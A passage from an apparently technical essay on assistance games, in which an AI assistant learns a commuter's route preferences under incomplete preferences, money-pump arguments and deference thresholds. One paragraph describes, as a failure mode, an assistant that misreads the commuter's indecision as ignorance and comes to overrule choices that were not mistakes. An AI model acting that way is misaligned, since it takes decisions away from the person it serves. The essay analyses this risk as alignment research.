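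The result for a rational person holds when the assistant knows the utilities. If the proposal is better, the person accepts it, so deferring loses nothing. Otherwise, the person keeps the status quo, which the proposal doesn't dominate.

However, the proof has a gap when the assistant is uncertain. It applies the one-utility argument to each utility separately, which assumes that the person gets the higher payoff on every utility. Someone who accepts only proposals that are better on all utilities doesn't always get it. Suppose the proposal's gains on two utilities are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Acting at once brings an average gain of 1 on each utility. If the assistant defers, a rational person accepts the proposal only when both gains are positive, which happens about 71% of the time. Counting rejected proposals as zero gain,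 deferring brings an average gain of about 0.91 on each utility. Acting at once is therefore better on average for both utilities, even though it never dominates deferring once the utilities are known.

Even where the result holds, it is weaker than its counterpart for a single utility. The undecided commuter keeps B if the assistant defers and gets A+ if it doesn't, and neither outcome dominates the other. Dominance therefore permits the assistant to defer but gives it no reason to. A designer who wants the commuter to settle such cases must add a separate rule for that.

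The game also has one person, one proposal, and honest messages that don't reduce the payoff. For the version with one utility, Benavoli and colleagues show that when messages do reduce the payoff, an assistant that is certain of the utility never defers, even to a rational person, and an uncertain one defers only when the expected benefit exceeds the loss.

### Gaps over a series of choices

Choices that are acceptable one at a time can add up to a bad result. In Mandler's test from the previous section, the undecided commuter swaps A+ for B and then B for A, and ends up worse off. An assistant that handles each swap separately can leave the commuter worse off in the same way.

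*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) uses sequences like this to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness. A related argument is that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will maximise expected utility, because any other agent is liable to pursue a strategy worse than another available one. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this. It proposes that an agent can avoid the loss by never settling for an option worse than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, after giving up A+ for B, the commuter can keep B but can't switch to A.

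This rule prevents losses but can miss gains. Suppose the commuter starts with A, can swap it for B, and can later swap B for A+. Refusing the first swap leaves them with A when they could have had A+, a better route. To avoid this, the assistant has to compare whole plans. A plan can end in A, B or A+. Ending in A is ruled out because A+ is better, so every acceptable plan begins with a swap to B.

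*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* develops a rule of this kind, Dynamic Strong Maximality, under which an agent chooses among plans that are acceptable at the time. The rule is meant to keep the agent from ever accepting a sure loss or passing up a sure gain. Its name echoes Strong Maximality, a rule for single choices from Bradley's (2015) *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. Bradley argues that rationality doesn't require complete preferences.

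Planning makes the commuter's choices depend on their history. A commuter who holds B and is offered A must refuse if they gave up A+ earlier, but may accept if they have always had B, even though their preferences and present options are the same in both cases. A critic can object that A+ is gone and shouldn't affect a choice between what remains. A defender can reply that the commuter never has to act against a preference, since their history matters only when their preferences don't rank the options. The assistant also has to remember that history, and it can't plan around offers it doesn't expect.

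The rule also preserves less of the gap than it seems to. In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, one reader objects that the proposal merely "frontloads all the trammelling". Trammelling is the process by which an agent with incomplete preferences gradually comes to behave as if they were complete. The earlier proof about single demonstrations supports part of the objection. It implies that, in a finite decision process with random choices allowed, an assistant that never follows a dominated plan will act as if the commuter had a single w between 0.3 and 0.7. The commuter's indecision leaves the assistant free to choose among plans, but once it has chosen, its behaviour no longer shows the gap.

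A simpler policy is to pick one weight in the range and apply it every day. This also avoids the losing swaps, and the learner doesn't have to remember past offers. But it fixes the commuter's trade-off indefinitely, whereas a plan can cover one week and leave the next open.

### Which mistake costs more

Wang doubts that a learner could reliably tell incomparability from ignorance in practice, so the assistant has to allow for mistaking one for the other.

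If the assistant mistakes its own ignorance of w for a gap in the commuter's preferences, it stops looking for an answer that exists. Suppose it believes A+ and B are both acceptable, so it tosses a coin between them every morning. If the commuter has a single w, equally likely to be anywhere in the range, the coin gives an average utility of 2.68, compared with 2.85 for taking A+ and 3.01 for asking. A commuter with w = 0.6 loses 0.98 in utility every time the coin selects B, and these losses continue because the assistant has stopped treating the commuter's choices as evidence about w.

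If the assistant treats a gap as ignorance, a single choice may do the commuter no harm, since A+ was acceptable anyway. The harm comes from what the assistant wrongly infers. As in the earlier examples, if the undecided commuter picks A over B, the assistant raises its lower limit for w to 0.5 and then treats a later choice of B over A+ as a mistake. It is now more certain of the commuter's utility and less confident in their judgement, and in the assistance game both changes reduce its reason to defer. If it can act without permission, it may overrule choices that were not mistakes.

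Tossing a coin and always taking A+ each suit one reading better than the other. Letting the commuter decide works reasonably well under both:

| What the assistant does | If the commuter has one w and knows it | If the commuter has no settled w |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | Loses 0.34 on average | Acceptable on one morning |
| Always takes A+ | Loses 0.16 on average | Acceptable, but fixes the trade-off |
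| Lets the commuter decide | Loses only the cost of asking | The commuter settles the trade-off |

The losses are relative to taking the better route every time. A commuter who has one w but doesn't know its value gains nothing by deciding on the spot, because they would also have to guess.

When deciding whether to ask, the assistant can account for its doubt about the reading. Suppose asking about A+ and B carries a penalty of 0.05, and the answer is worth 0.16 if the commuter knows their w and nothing if they have none. For a single morning, asking is worthwhile if the assistant thinks the probability that the commuter knows their w is above about 30%. If the answer will guide ten mornings, the threshold falls to about 3%. Both thresholds would be lower if the calculation included any value the undecided commuter places on making the choice.

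The assistant should then record the answer in a way that fits either reading. It can follow "A+" today without removing every w below 0.444 from the range. If the commuter gives the same answer across varied routes, with "neither" available each time, the assistant can start to narrow the range. If they pick A+ on some mornings and B on others, it should keep the range unchanged and check that the choices don't add up to a plan the commuter would reject as a whole.
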